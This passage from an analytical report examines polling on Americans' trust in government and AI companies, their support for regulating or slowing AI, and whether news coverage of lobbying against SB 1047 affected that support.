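Many people want the government to do more about AI, though they don't trust the government much. In the AIMS survey, people leaned towards government regulation to slow AI down, but their trust in governments on AI averaged only 3.09 on a scale from 1 to 7. They tended to agree that governments had the power to enforce rules on AI effectively, so they may have doubted governments' judgment or motives more than their power. In October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67 percent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, though some may disapprove of him on most subjects.

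People may still want rules partly because they do not trust the companies either. Trust in companies averaged 3.42 in the AIMS survey, and in March 2026 only 5 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac that the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. They may also want someone else to write the rules, since Navigator found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI.

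A Fox News poll of 1,001 voters from December 2025 found broad support for caution on AI but disagreement over who should oversee it. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that 80 percent preferred careful development to rapid development. When asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president, while about 10 percent wanted no regulation. Even if everyone who preferred speed chose the industry or no regulation, close to a fifth of voters must have wanted caution without government oversight.

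Researchers disagree about whether trust affects support at all. In the AIMS survey, Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted government more supported slowing AI more, while people who trusted AI companies more supported it less. But people who trusted governments also tended to trust companies, and before the researchers adjusted for trust in companies and in AI itself, their overall measure of trust in government had almost no connection with support for slowing AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in either government or technology firms across seven countries. They asked only whether AI required regulation, which people can accept more easily than a slowdown.

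In both studies, people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of oversight. In the AIMS survey, support for slowing AI was about three times as strongly associated with perceived risk as with trust in government. However, only one of the four risk questions was about extinction, and the other three were about general harm to people.

### What this means for the two claims about coverage

The share of Americans who wanted more regulation of the AI industry rose by 15 points in the year to September 2024, while Politico was reporting on AI advisers and lobbyists and the press was covering the fight over SB 1047. Support might have risen further without these strategy stories, but they did not turn enough people against oversight to reverse the trend. Worry about extinction fell over roughly the same period, so it does not have to move with support for regulation.

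Strategy coverage could have reduced support for a particular bill more than support for regulation in general. Few people had firm views on SB 1047, and the September poll suggests that learning who opposed it made some Democrats less supportive. Coverage could also have led people to favour rules but distrust anyone who proposed to write them. That would fit the gap between support for safety measures and support for a new regulator, though people often like a goal better than the agency that pursues it.

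The opposite claim is that stories about company lobbying strengthened support for oversight. The American Prospect, for example, reported that the first three members of Congress to sign a letter against SB 1047 had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI and software companies, their employees and AI investors. Readers could reasonably have concluded that the industry feared the bill because it would work.

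The polls are consistent with this. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI's leaders did not represent their interests rose from 37 to 47 percent, and the share who thought the government was not doing enough rose by five points. But the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 56 to 70 percent, and that increase could explain both changes even if news about lobbying had no effect.

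Stories about lobbying may reduce trust in politicians as well as in companies. In the AIMS results, after further adjustment for perceived risk, people one standard deviation lower in trust in government supported slowing AI 0.16 standard deviations less, while people one standard deviation lower in trust in companies supported it 0.14 standard deviations more. The survey cannot establish that these associations are causal, but if they are, a story that reduced both kinds of trust equally would leave support roughly unchanged.
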